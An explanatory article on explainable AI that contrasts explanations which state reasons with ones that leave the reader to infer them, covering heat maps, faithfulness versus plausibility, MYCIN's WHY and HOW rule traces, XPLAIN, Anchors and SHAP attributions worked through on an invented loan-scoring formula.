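# Explicit and implicit explanations from AI systems, in numbers, pictures, words and combinations

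## Stated reasons and reasons left to the reader

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the results of AI systems understandable to people. Many of these systems are neural networks, which compute a result from the input using millions of numbers learned from examples. Nobody can tell from those numbers why the system reached its result, so developers add an explanation, a further output meant to help a person understand why. Explanations can be sentences, numbers, pictures, rules or mixtures of these, and they vary widely in how much of the reason they contain.

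An imaginary program examines a chest X-ray and returns one word, "pneumonia". It can explain this result with a sentence, a number or a picture.

The sentence "Pneumonia, because there is a dense white patch at the base of the right lung" states its reason, so the reader has little to add. A doctor may want to know why the patch points to pneumonia and not to fluid or a tumour, and may well disagree, but can check the stated reason against the image.

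A reader who sees "Lower right lung: +0.42" needs to know the scale, what the program compared this image with, and whether 0.42 is a lot. Even then, the reader knows only that something in the lower right lung pushed the result towards pneumonia, and has to work out what it was.

The picture is a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the image regions that most affected the result, and it is red over the same spot. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a study of clinicians, points out that heat maps show where a model focused but not what it focused on. The red might lie over the white patch, the edge of a rib or a pen mark. A doctor who knows what pneumonia looks like will see the patch under the red and conclude that the program found it. That may be correct, but *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, lists surgical staples, skin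 markings, pen annotations and scanner artefacts among the things that heat maps tend to highlight, and warns that clinicians may infer a mechanism where none exists. Developers of pneumonia software use explanation methods extensively, according to the survey *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images*, which also cites a study that found the results superficial or misleading for individual cases.

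The sentence is an explicit explanation, meaning an output that states why the system reached its result. The statement is false if there is no white patch, or if the patch had nothing to do with the program's answer. The number and the heat map are implicit explanations. They supply weights, regions or, in other systems, examples, and the reader must work out the reason from these.

The line between stated reasons and reasons left to the reader is not entirely sharp. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats heat maps as claims too, about which parts of the input were more relevant than others to the decision. A heat map can therefore be wrong, though it claims much less than a stated reason does. It shows only that a region mattered, and the reader infers the reason, such as a white patch in that region. That inference can be wrong even when the map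 is correct.

### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers have several times drawn roughly this distinction between stated reasons and reasons left to the reader, under different names. Some definitions don't separate the two. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) adopts one in which an explainable AI "produces details or reasons" to make its functioning clear. Under this definition, a heat map qualifies as details and a sentence containing "because" qualifies as reasons, so both count as explanations.

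Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, are stricter. They sort AI systems into four groups:

- An opaque system returns results and nothing else, either because its owner keeps the workings secret or because looking inside would not help.
- An interpretable system lets the user study the mathematics. A regression model, for instance, multiplies each feature of the input (age, say, or temperature) by a weight and adds up the products, so a user can compare the weights and see which features count most.
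- A comprehensible system emits symbols along with its result, mostly words but also pictures, and the user relates these to the result by intuition and background knowledge. The inside of such a system can be completely opaque.
- A truly explainable system would carry out that last step as well, and hand the user a finished line of reasoning.

Much of the field's work at the time was on interpretable and comprehensible systems. Doran and colleagues think these systems enable explanations but do not provide them. They warn that two analysts with different background knowledge can study the same weights or the same marked-up picture and reach different explanations of the system's decision, neither of which came from the system. To address this, they propose a reasoning engine that would combine the symbols a system emits with a store of knowledge about how the things they stand for are related,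 and deduce from both how the symbols bear on the decision.

They set a higher bar than the one for an explicit explanation. They treat text accompanying a result as raw material, just like pictures, and hold that rules show how a system decided but not why. The sentence about the white patch would probably not satisfy them unless it was backed by some reasoning over medical knowledge. Their own comparison with a doctor shows how hard this standard is to maintain. In their view, a doctor who tells a patient which test results point to the diagnosis is acting like a comprehensible system, one that leaves the explaining to the user, though most patients would say the doctor had explained it.

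Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar distinction using terms from philosophy. Extracting and displaying the chain of causes behind a result is causal attribution. Miller argues that this is not the same as giving an explanation, though a person could use the display to arrive at one, and that for most AI models it is unreasonable to expect a lay user to interpret such a chain, however well it is presented. Miller adds that attribution is often the easy part, because the causes are already accessible in the underlying models. That fits systems with hand-written rules better than it fits neural networks.

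The most detailed version is a scale. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, complain that many systems offer "just clues or hints", such as feature lists, decision trees and heat maps, and they rank explanations on seven levels by how well each supports a user who is trying to make sense of the system. Level 1 covers the features that the system picked up on, which is where heat maps and feature weights go. Level 2 consists of cases that the system got right and Level 3 of cases that it got wrong. Decision rules come in at Level 4, and with them explanations "go beyond cues and hints, to reasons". Level 5 gives the reasons for failures. At Level 6 the user can explore how the result would change with a different input, and at Level 7 the user can correct the system or its explanations in return. (Decision trees appear among the hints in the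 article's abstract and at Level 4 in its discussion, so the border moves a little even within one text.)

The team then scored 34 systems described in 33 articles. Two raters working separately agreed on only about half of the scores at first, which suggests that even specialists find it hard to tell a hint from a reason. Everyone agreed after three rounds and some rewriting of the definitions. In the final list, 14 of the 34 systems stop at Levels 1 to 3, meaning they offer cues and examples but no reasons.

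The scale does not quite match the distinction between explicit and implicit explanations, though, because it measures depth of support, regardless of whether the output asserts anything. An explicit explanation can therefore rank as shallow. For example, one of the systems identifies an organ in a radiograph as the bladder "because it is stretched and it is below the right kidney". Hoffman and colleagues put this explicit explanation at Level 1, presumably because it gives two surface features and doesn't show how the program weighs them.

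### Other meanings of the same two words

Other researchers use "explicit" and "implicit" in different senses. In *A Multi-Component Framework for the Analysis and Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Atakishiyev and colleagues (2021) rank systems from Level 0, where the user gets a bare result, to Level 4, where the user can hold a conversation about it. Level 1 systems provide "explicit explanations", such as a heat map. Here "explicit" means only that the system shows some explanation. They also describe heat maps on neural networks as superficial "hints", useful to a programmer who is debugging but not much help to a lay person. Kim and colleagues therefore hold about the same opinion of heat maps as Hoffman's team, but use different terms.

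The other source of confusion is newer and comes from research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning as two stages, in which the model first produces a series of intermediate steps and then an answer that depends on them. The paper calls the reasoning explicit if the model writes the steps out as text (its chain of thought), and implicit if the steps stay inside the model as internal states and only the answer comes out. The main attraction of implicit reasoning is that it is faster and uses less computation. This distinction is about how the model computes its answer, not whether it gives the reader a reason. A model that worked out "pneumonia" without writing any steps could still add "because there is a white patch", which would be an explicit explanation of implicit reasoning.

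### Formats

Whether an explanation is explicit or implicit is separate from its format, the form it takes. Explicit explanations need not be text, and implicit ones need not be numbers or pictures, although the X-ray example suggests that pairing.

*Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) sorts the methods in more than 200 articles into five formats. Numerical explanations are values or tables of values that show which features had the largest effect. They include feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output, often a Shapley value. Rules have an "if … then" form, such as "if a person is in the USA and is aged over 28 and at most 37, then they earn more than $50,000". Textual explanations are statements in ordinary language, such as one that identifies a bird as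 a Brewer Blackbird because it is "a blackbird with a white eye and long pointy black beak". Visual explanations include heat maps and graphs of a network's layers. Mixed explanations combine any of these formats.

Format is a property of the explanation, not of the system it explains. Vilone and Longo give the example of Feature Tweaking, a method for explaining random forests. These are large collections of decision trees, so they consist entirely of rules. Vilone and Longo nevertheless class the method's explanations as numerical because its output is a number, the size of the change in the input that would move a case into another class.

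Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, distinguish four formats: numerical, visual, textual and interactive. Their textual format includes rules as well as counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the result to change. Their interactive format covers tools that let the user change the input and watch the output, though this is perhaps more a way of using an explanation than a form of one. Their observation that one explanation can move between formats is more useful than the list. The same Shapley values can appear as a table, a bar chart or a verbal summary, and many pictures are drawn from numbers. Changing the format can change what a reader takes away, but it adds no new reasons to the material.

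In the table below, the loan rule and the entries on the vehicle, the film, the vital signs and the video game describe systems that Hoffman's team scored. The other entries are invented.

| Format | Explicit: the output states the reason | Implicit: the reader constructs it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | A points tally with its cut-off: "patch 3 + fever 2 = 5; pneumonia from 4 upwards" | "Lower right lung: +0.42" |
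| Rule | The rule that made this loan a good one: 23 or more satisfactory trades, a risk estimate of 70 or more, a revolving burden under 63 | A printout of all the program's rules, with no mark on those that applied |
| Text | "The vehicle slows because … the light is red" | A film recommendation with a sentence on how many viewers rated the film highly |
| Picture | A flow chart with a label at every fork and the path of this case marked | A heat map |
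| Mixture | Charts of a patient's vital signs beside the conditions under which the system would predict shock | Heat maps of a video game beside a bar chart of the reward for each possible move |

Text does not necessarily give a reason. If the sentence about the vehicle ended after "slows", it would only report an action, which a passenger could have noticed without help. Pictures can give reasons too. Hoffman's team gave Level 4 to a diagram of about 100 genes arranged in a circle, with lines representing the rules that link one gene to another. They noted, however, that the diagram showed the rules the system had found in the data, but not how it had found them.

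The video game display combined a heat map of what the program responded to with a bar showing the reward for each move. At first it seemed to the scorers to reveal the program's reasoning. On a closer look they decided it was a collection of different cues, so the explanation was still implicit. The system reached only Level 3, which it earned by also showing failures.

### When an explanation arises, and how much it covers

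A post hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces after the result, as when a second program colours in the X-ray once the first has returned "pneumonia". An explanation can also be built into the system from the start, which Vilone and Longo call ante hoc. Kim and colleagues describe a classifier for reviews in which one component picks out a few pieces of the text and another assigns the class from those pieces alone. The pieces then serve as the justification. Building the explanation in may often be safer, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a system described as "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as a post hoc method. Researchers had long treated attention weights, the numbers by which a language-processing network gives some words more influence than others, as a built-in explanation, until several studies cast doubt on whether those weights reflect how the network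 decides.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one result, for example that the program labelled an X-ray as pneumonia because of a particular patch. A global explanation covers the system's overall behaviour, for example that dense patches low in the lung raise the program's score. Dhar and colleagues expect developers and auditors to want global explanations, and doctors, bankers, patients and customers to want local ones, since they are dealing with a particular case. Hoffman and colleagues find the distinction convenient but seductive. When people explain a complicated system to each other, they use instances to illustrate how it works, and each instance also hints at how the system works in general. Somebody who sees ten heat maps will form a view of the whole program, whether or not the maps justify it.

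### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the system actually did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. If the X-ray program had actually reacted to a metal marker that one hospital puts on its images, a heat map with its red spot on the marker would be faithful, though most doctors would find it absurd, and the sentence about the white patch would be plausible but false.

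Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue forcefully for distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones, though they did not invent the terms. As an example, they describe a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions from explanations written by people. It gets better at producing explanations that people would accept, but nothing in its training ties the text to how the model decided. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful can be the worst combination. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

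Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve users' decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical heat map that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the map looks sensible, and would do better at their task. Yet every map would be false, because the highlights had nothing to do with the model's decision. The argument holds wherever better-looking explanations happen to accompany better answers.

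The explanation still has to be tested against the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that passing a check means nothing unless the check could have refuted the explanation. One such check is erasure, which here means covering the red region of the X-ray and running the program again. If the program still returns "pneumonia", that counts against the heat map. But this check assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg spell out without endorsing. If the image has two white patches and either would have been enough for the diagnosis, covering one of them changes nothing, although the program used both.

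They find two more assumptions behind the usual tests. The first is that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently has failed. The second is that a model which treats two similar inputs alike must have reasoned alike about them, so the explanations should be similar too. Neither assumption is obviously true; two doctors, for example, can agree on every diagnosis but reason differently. The November 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary from one task or model to another.

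An explanation only approximates what the model did. It leaves things out, so it will be inaccurate for some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". Instead of asking whether a method is faithful, they would ask how faithful it is for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input space. Heat maps might be faithful enough for a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable, but not for one that answers questions.

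Explicit explanations are not necessarily better, because they can give the wrong reason. The reasoning engine that Doran and colleagues hoped for would produce a complete argument from the symbols to the decision. That argument could be valid, readable and medically sound even if the underlying model had reacted to the metal marker. An explicit explanation saves readers from having to construct a reason themselves, but its finished form may also make them less likely to ask whether the reason is the right one.

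Even a faithful explanation can mislead the reader. In a second paper from 2020, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg recall a 1944 experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people who watched animated shapes credited them with emotions and intentions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people do the same with the decisions of AI models. For example, a doctor who sees red over a white patch may conclude that the program noticed the patch and took it for a sign of infection. That conclusion can be false even if the red region did drive the result.

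## MYCIN, a medical program that quoted its rules

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection. Researchers at Stanford University began it in 1972, first for bacterial infections of the blood and later for meningitis. Laboratories often needed 24 to 48 hours or more to identify a bacterium, so doctors had to choose drugs before they knew what they were treating. Many of these doctors were not specialists in infection. The doctor answered MYCIN's questions, and the program then listed the organisms that might be responsible and recommended drugs and doses.

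MYCIN was an expert system, a program whose knowledge came from rules supplied by specialists. In *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) describe a version with about 200 rules, and the number later grew to about 500. They let the doctor interrupt the program and ask for its reasons because they did not want a "black box" that simply printed orders. MYCIN answered by displaying the rules it was using, which makes it about the plainest example of an explicit explainer.

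### Reasoning backwards from a goal

Under Rule 009, one of the shorter rules, if the organism is gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye in a standard laboratory test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The program stored this rule as a few lines of code in the language LISP. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, explains that the team wrote all the rules from 60 building blocks. Each block had a template, so the program could turn any rule into English.

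MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and retrieved every rule that could draw a conclusion about it. If a rule had a condition that was still unknown, determining it became a new goal with its own rules. When the rules could not settle something, MYCIN prompted the doctor for the answer. For facts that a laboratory usually reports, it prompted the doctor before trying the rules. It tried all the rules for a goal unless one gave an answer with certainty, because several uncertain rules might support different conclusions.

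Scott and colleagues print part of a consultation in which the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The question was part of identifying the organism. Rule 003 could identify it, but only once its category of bacteria was established. Rule 037 could establish the category, but one of its conditions was that the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN had no rule for working that out, so the user had to supply the answer.

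### WHY and HOW

The doctor in this consultation types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, then displays Rule 037 in two parts. According to the first part, MYCIN has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. According to the second, if the infection also began outside hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

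The doctor types WHY again. This time MYCIN replies that the category is needed to identify the organism, and it shows Rule 003. The doctor then types HOW to find out where one of the established facts, the claim about oxygen, came from. MYCIN cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for growth with or without oxygen and 0.2 for growth only without it. When the doctor types HOW a last time, about the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

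These commands worked because MYCIN recorded the consultation as a tree. Each goal was a point in the tree, stored with the rules that the program had tried for it and whether they had succeeded. WHY moved up one step towards the main goal, and HOW moved down a branch to the rules or answers that had established a fact. A doctor who kept asking would reach either the top of the tree or something they had typed in.

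The feature began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, and the team realised that an English version would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. A later survey of 200 physicians supported this idea, as they rated good explanations the most important requirement for such a program.

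### A number inside a stated reason

The 0.8 in these rules is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how strongly the evidence counts for or against a conclusion. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, stresses that it stands for a change in belief and not for a probability. When two rules both supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their factors like this:

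CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

Suppose one rule supports *E. coli* with 0.4 and another with 0.7. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.6 between the total and certainty, which is 1. The second closes seven tenths of that gap, adding 0.42 and bringing the total to 0.82. The order makes no difference, since 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 is also 0.82. More supporting rules push the total closer to 1 without reaching it, and five rules at 0.4 are enough to bring it to 0.92.

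A score of 0.82 does not mean an 82% chance, though a doctor might well read it that way. In one consultation, MYCIN listed the possible identities of a single organism as *E. coli* (0.74), *Bacteroides* (0.7) and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.4), along with several weaker candidates. The first three scores add up to 1.84, whereas probabilities would total at most 1, because the organism could only be one of them.

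Heckerman worked out that the formula agrees with probability theory only if a positive factor equals (λ − 1)/λ, where λ is how many times more likely the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. A factor of 0.82 then corresponds to a λ of about 5.6. MYCIN would display 0.82 whether the evidence raised the chance of *E. coli* from 1% to about 5% or from 50% to about 85%.

Even this reading requires the evidence from the two rules to be independent. Heckerman's example is a person who hears from the radio, the television and a newspaper that thousands have died at Chernobyl, and then learns that all three reports came from one source. The formula would still count the reports as three pieces of evidence.

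The people who wrote the rules did not fully agree on what the numbers meant. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter from the project, says that most of them mixed probability with harms and benefits. For example, the bacterium *Pseudomonas* got extra weight in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. Some numbers also reflected how much the rule's author trusted it. In an exchange of messages in 1976, William Clancey, then a student on the project, objected that nobody was sure how 0.05 differed from 0.1. Jan Aikins worried that precise definitions would only lead doctors elsewhere to disagree.

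MYCIN's formula for combining evidence also changed. At first the program subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it, so a single contrary rule at 0.8 reduced support of 0.999 to 0.199, just under the 0.2 threshold for treating a conclusion as known. From about 1977, a new formula gave 0.99 for the same evidence.

The exact values of the factors had little effect on the treatment MYCIN recommended. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding the factors in the rules to progressively coarser scales. With only 0, 0.5 and 1 available, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases but the treatment changed in only three, probably because one drug covers many organisms. A doctor should therefore not read much into the difference between 0.7 and 0.8. MYCIN's explanations gave reasons in words, but readers had to work out for themselves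 what the numbers meant.

### The rules it quoted were the rules that ran

MYCIN's explanations were at least faithful to the program. Davis and colleagues describe how LISP executed each rule directly and the explanation program translated that same rule into English. Changing a rule therefore changed its explanation. The rule on the screen was the one the program had used, so nobody had to check the explanation by covering up parts of the input, as with a heat map.

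A stored message is not guaranteed to match the program's code. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, points out that programmers can change either the code or the text that describes it and forget to update the other. Explanations made directly from the code avoid this problem, provided the translation is correct.

The guarantee covered only what was in the rules. MYCIN's diagnosis ran on rules, but its choice of drugs originally ran on ordinary code that the explanation program could not read, so Clancey worked on moving that choice into rules. The explanation program also did not read the code that decided when to try each rule. Programmers had written their knowledge of that code into the explanation program by hand.

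MYCIN would have displayed a medically false rule as accurately as a true one, so a rule it quoted faithfully could still be a bad reason.

### What a rule leaves out

Clancey ran into another problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule reads: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Looking back in Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. He had written an essay about it in 1975. (The age is 7 in his later account.)

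*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) explains the reason in several steps. Tetracycline binds chemically in growing bones and is deposited there. This discolours the child's permanent teeth, which is undesirable, so the doctor should not give the drug. MYCIN contained none of these steps, so it could quote the rule to a student but could not explain why the rule was right.

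The missing steps matter in practice because experts need to know what a rule is for to judge when to break it, as Clancey notes they sometimes do in unusual cases. A doctor who knows that the danger is stained teeth can weigh it against the danger of the infection, rather than just obeying or ignoring the rule.

Some conditions were also included for non-medical reasons. One rule required that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition only kept the program from bringing up alcoholism when the patient was a child, but MYCIN displayed both conditions in the same way. Although the explanation described the program accurately, a student could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the disease itself depended on being over 17.

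It is hard to say how much justification would be enough. The tetracycline chain can continue down to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thinks most people are satisfied long before that, once the explanation reaches something they already accept, such as that nobody wants black teeth. But an explanation can satisfy people and still be wrong. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat glucose". Biologists had since discredited this explanation, but it still helped students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis.

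### XPLAIN, which kept the justifications

Swartout made much the same complaint about a different program in the same year, and built a remedy. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor helped doctors set the dose of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. When a user asked why it needed the level of calcium in the blood, it replied that its main goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. It could not explain that high calcium makes digitalis more dangerous. The programmers had used that fact to write the program, but the program did not need to contain it to run.

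Swartout's system, XPLAIN, wrote the advisor's code and kept a record of how it did so. It started from a set of medical facts about causes and a set of general principles. The facts were that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis can each make other parts of the heart take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a fatal disturbance of the heartbeat. One principle was to lower the dose if the patient has a condition that causes the same danger as the drug. XPLAIN matched this principle against the facts, found that low potassium and high calcium both fitted, and wrote a piece of code for each.

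When a doctor asks the new advisor why it needs the potassium level, the program justifies the request by naming the danger, explaining that low potassium and digitalis both contribute to it, and concluding that it will reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks about calcium, the program gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium.

This is better than adding a paragraph of medical background to each of MYCIN's rules, because XPLAIN wrote the code using the same facts it gives as justification. Without the fact about potassium, it would not have written the potassium check. However, XPLAIN can't justify anything beyond its stored facts, which somebody has to supply. Swartout had rebuilt only the major portions of the old advisor, and acknowledged the objection that getting a computer to write such programs might be too hard.

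### Rules extracted from learned models

Research on MYCIN eventually ended, as *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* records, but the program's style of explanation lasted longer. By 1990, almost all commercial kits for building expert systems could display a trace of the rules behind a result. In 2025 and 2026, rule traces are still used in software whose rules people write by hand. For example, insurers, banks and public agencies use business-rule systems to check whether an application meets set conditions, and these systems can log which rules applied to a case.

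Most current AI models learned from examples and have no such rules to show, but a separate method can still search for a rule that describes how the model behaves. The best-known such method is Anchors, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018. It produces a rule for a single result. As long as the rule's conditions hold, changing the rest of the input should rarely change that result.

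*A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) shows an example rule from a model that uses health records to predict whether patients will die. The rule's only condition is that a field named "M Best" has the value 1b, and the prediction is "Dead". The rule has a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.22.

Precision is the probability that the model gives the same result for another input that satisfies the rule. If f is the model, x the case in question and z a random variation of x that satisfies rule r, then

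Precision(r) = P(f(z) = f(x))

Coverage is the share of inputs to which the rule applies. So about 96% of the varied records with this value should get the same prediction, and the rule applies to about 22% of cases. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up Anchors by reusing rules from earlier cases. It defines the method's goal as finding the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach a chosen precision with high probability.

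*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of the method, builds its rule one condition at a time, each time adding the one that raises precision most, until precision is high enough. It favors short rules because longer ones cover fewer cases.

The result is an explicit explanation that looks like one of MYCIN's rules, but it is only an approximation. A precision of 0.96 leaves room for exceptions. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that precision cannot in general be computed exactly, so Anchors estimates it from a sample of varied inputs, and varying them differently can change the number. The rule also applies only to inputs that meet its conditions. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023) warns that rules can become long or cover very few cases when an input is close to the point where the model would change its answer, which is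 often when people most want an explanation.

More importantly, the model never used the rule. Suppose the X-ray program from the first section reacts to a hospital's metal marker, and nearly all the sampled images with a white patch also show the marker. The rule "if there is a white patch, then pneumonia" could predict the program's output for those images with very high precision, but it would give the wrong reason for that output.

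How closely an extracted rule matches a model depends on both the method and the model. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compared several methods on models made of decision trees. Anchors always stayed above its default precision of 0.95. The paper's own method usually reached only 0.8 to 0.9 on two of the three kinds of model, but on the most complex kind, its rules covered more cases than Anchors' rules on every dataset it could run. PyXAI, a tool made for tree models, almost always reached a precision of 1. Perfect precision is easier to reach with tree models than with a neural network because a decision tree already consists of rules.

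## A refused loan explained by feature contributions

An imaginary bank scores loan applicants with a formula that is simple enough to check by hand:

score = 700 − 40I − 60M − 20H − 30(I × M)

I stands for a low income, M for missed payments and H for a short credit history. Each is 1 if it applies to the applicant and 0 otherwise. The last term is an interaction, which subtracts another 30 points only if the applicant has both a low income and missed payments. The bank requires a score of at least 630 for a loan. An applicant with all three problems scores 550, so the bank refuses the loan.

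Real credit models have many more features and are much harder to read, but this formula is small enough that anyone can compare an explanation of the refusal with what the model does.

Feature attribution is an implicit explanation because the applicant has to work out a reason from a list of numbers. An extracted rule would at least give a condition for the result. The two best-known attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, can also give different numbers for this refusal even when both calculations are correct.

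### Sharing out 150 points

Each feature's contribution is measured from a reference case, here an applicant with none of the three problems, who scores 700. The refused applicant scores 550, and the attribution has to divide the 150-point difference among the three features.

The short credit history always takes 20 points off the score, but the effect of the missed payments depends on what else is wrong. If we turn the reference applicant into the refused one by adding one problem at a time, the missed payments take off 60 points when added before the low income and 90 when added after it, because they then also trigger the interaction penalty. Nothing in the formula makes one order more correct than another.

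Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in game theory in 1953, that of dividing a group's winnings among players whose usefulness depends on who else is playing. The Shapley value of a player, or here of a feature, is its average contribution over all possible orders. Three features have six orders:

| Order of adding | Low income (I) | Missed payments (M) | Short history (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, M, H | −40 | −90 | −20 |
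| I, H, M | −40 | −90 | −20 |
| H, I, M | −40 | −90 | −20 |
| M, I, H | −70 | −60 | −20 |
| M, H, I | −70 | −60 | −20 |
| H, M, I | −70 | −60 | −20 |
| Average | −55 | −75 | −20 |

The averages add up to −150, exactly the difference between the two applicants.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual formula, which goes through groups of features instead of orders:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

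The sum covers every group S that leaves out feature i. The number of features in the group is |S|, and d is the total number of features. In the loan example, v(S) is the score of somebody who has the problems in S and no others. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For missed payments there are four groups:

- no other problem: 1/3 × (640 − 700) = −20
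- low income: 1/6 × (570 − 660) = −15
- short history: 1/6 × (620 − 680) = −10
- low income and short history: 1/3 × (550 − 640) = −30

These also add up to −75.

A mathematical argument supports the averaging. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination. The contributions add up to the whole difference (efficiency). Two features that make the same difference in every combination get equal contributions (symmetry). A feature that never changes the result gets zero (uninformativeness). If a model is the sum of two others, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two (additivity). Under these properties, the low income and the missed payments each get half of the interaction penalty, 15 points, because the penalty disappears if either is absent.

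In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, a widely used tool that calculates Shapley values for AI models. The loan model has only eight combinations of features, but a model with 20 features has more than a million, so SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

### A wrong forecast from correct numbers

A customer who receives the list "low income −55, missed payments −75, short history −20" may well assume that fixing any one problem would raise the score by the number beside it. The customer would then expect a score of 550 + 75 = 625 without the missed payments, which is still a refusal. Clearing them up would seem pointless unless something else changed too.

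An applicant with a low income, a short history and no missed payments scores 640, and the bank approves the loan. The customer's forecast is 15 points too low because removing the missed payments removes the whole interaction penalty, including the half that the Shapley calculation had assigned to low income.

The −75 is still faithful to the model, because it is calculated from the model's own formula. It is the average effect of missed payments over all the orders in which the features can be added. But the customer needed to know the effect of missed payments for somebody who already has a low income and a short history, which is −90.

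Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, distinguish additive attributions from actionable ones, which this customer has confused. An attribution is additive if it splits the result into one number per feature, and actionable if a small change to an important feature will change the result. SHAP attributions are always additive but not always actionable.

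The loan customer wrongly concludes that removing the largest contribution is not enough. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who could make the opposite mistake. The patient's predicted risk of a heart attack depends most on cholesterol, so the patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone is enough, though the effect may depend on blood pressure and exercise. Both treat a feature's contribution as the effect of changing that feature alone.

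### A different reference case

The bank could also compare the refused applicant with somebody who has missed payments but has a good income and a long credit history. That person scores 640 and gets a loan, so the attribution now divides a difference of only 90 points among the features.

Missed payments get 0 because both people have them, so they cannot explain any of the difference. Low income gets −70 because it always adds the interaction penalty when payments have been missed. Short history stays at −20.

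The applicant, the formula and the refusal are the same as before, but the largest contribution is now zero. A customer who saw only this second list would be unlikely to guess that clearing the missed payments is the only single change that would have secured the loan. A higher income alone would have brought the score to 620, and a longer history alone to 570.

A customer might reasonably ask why the bank refused them when a neighbour who had also missed payments got a loan. The second list answers that question correctly with −70 and −20, and it should give no contribution for missed payments because both applicants had missed them. But a customer who sees the numbers without the comparison could misunderstand them.

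SHAP usually compares a case with a background sample of many cases instead of a single person. Suppose half the people in the sample have no problems, and missed payments are the only problem for the other half. Their average score is 670, and the contributions become −62.5 for low income, −37.5 for missed payments and −20 for short history. The contribution of missed payments is half what it was in the first list, only because half the sample has missed payments too. Christoph Molnar, the author of a book on SHAP, subtitled a 2025 post about background data "Or why height doesn't matter in the NBA", presumably because being two metres tall is remarkable in the general population but ordinary among professional basketball players.

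According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the background data defines what it means for a feature to be absent, so any one result has many possible sets of Shapley values.

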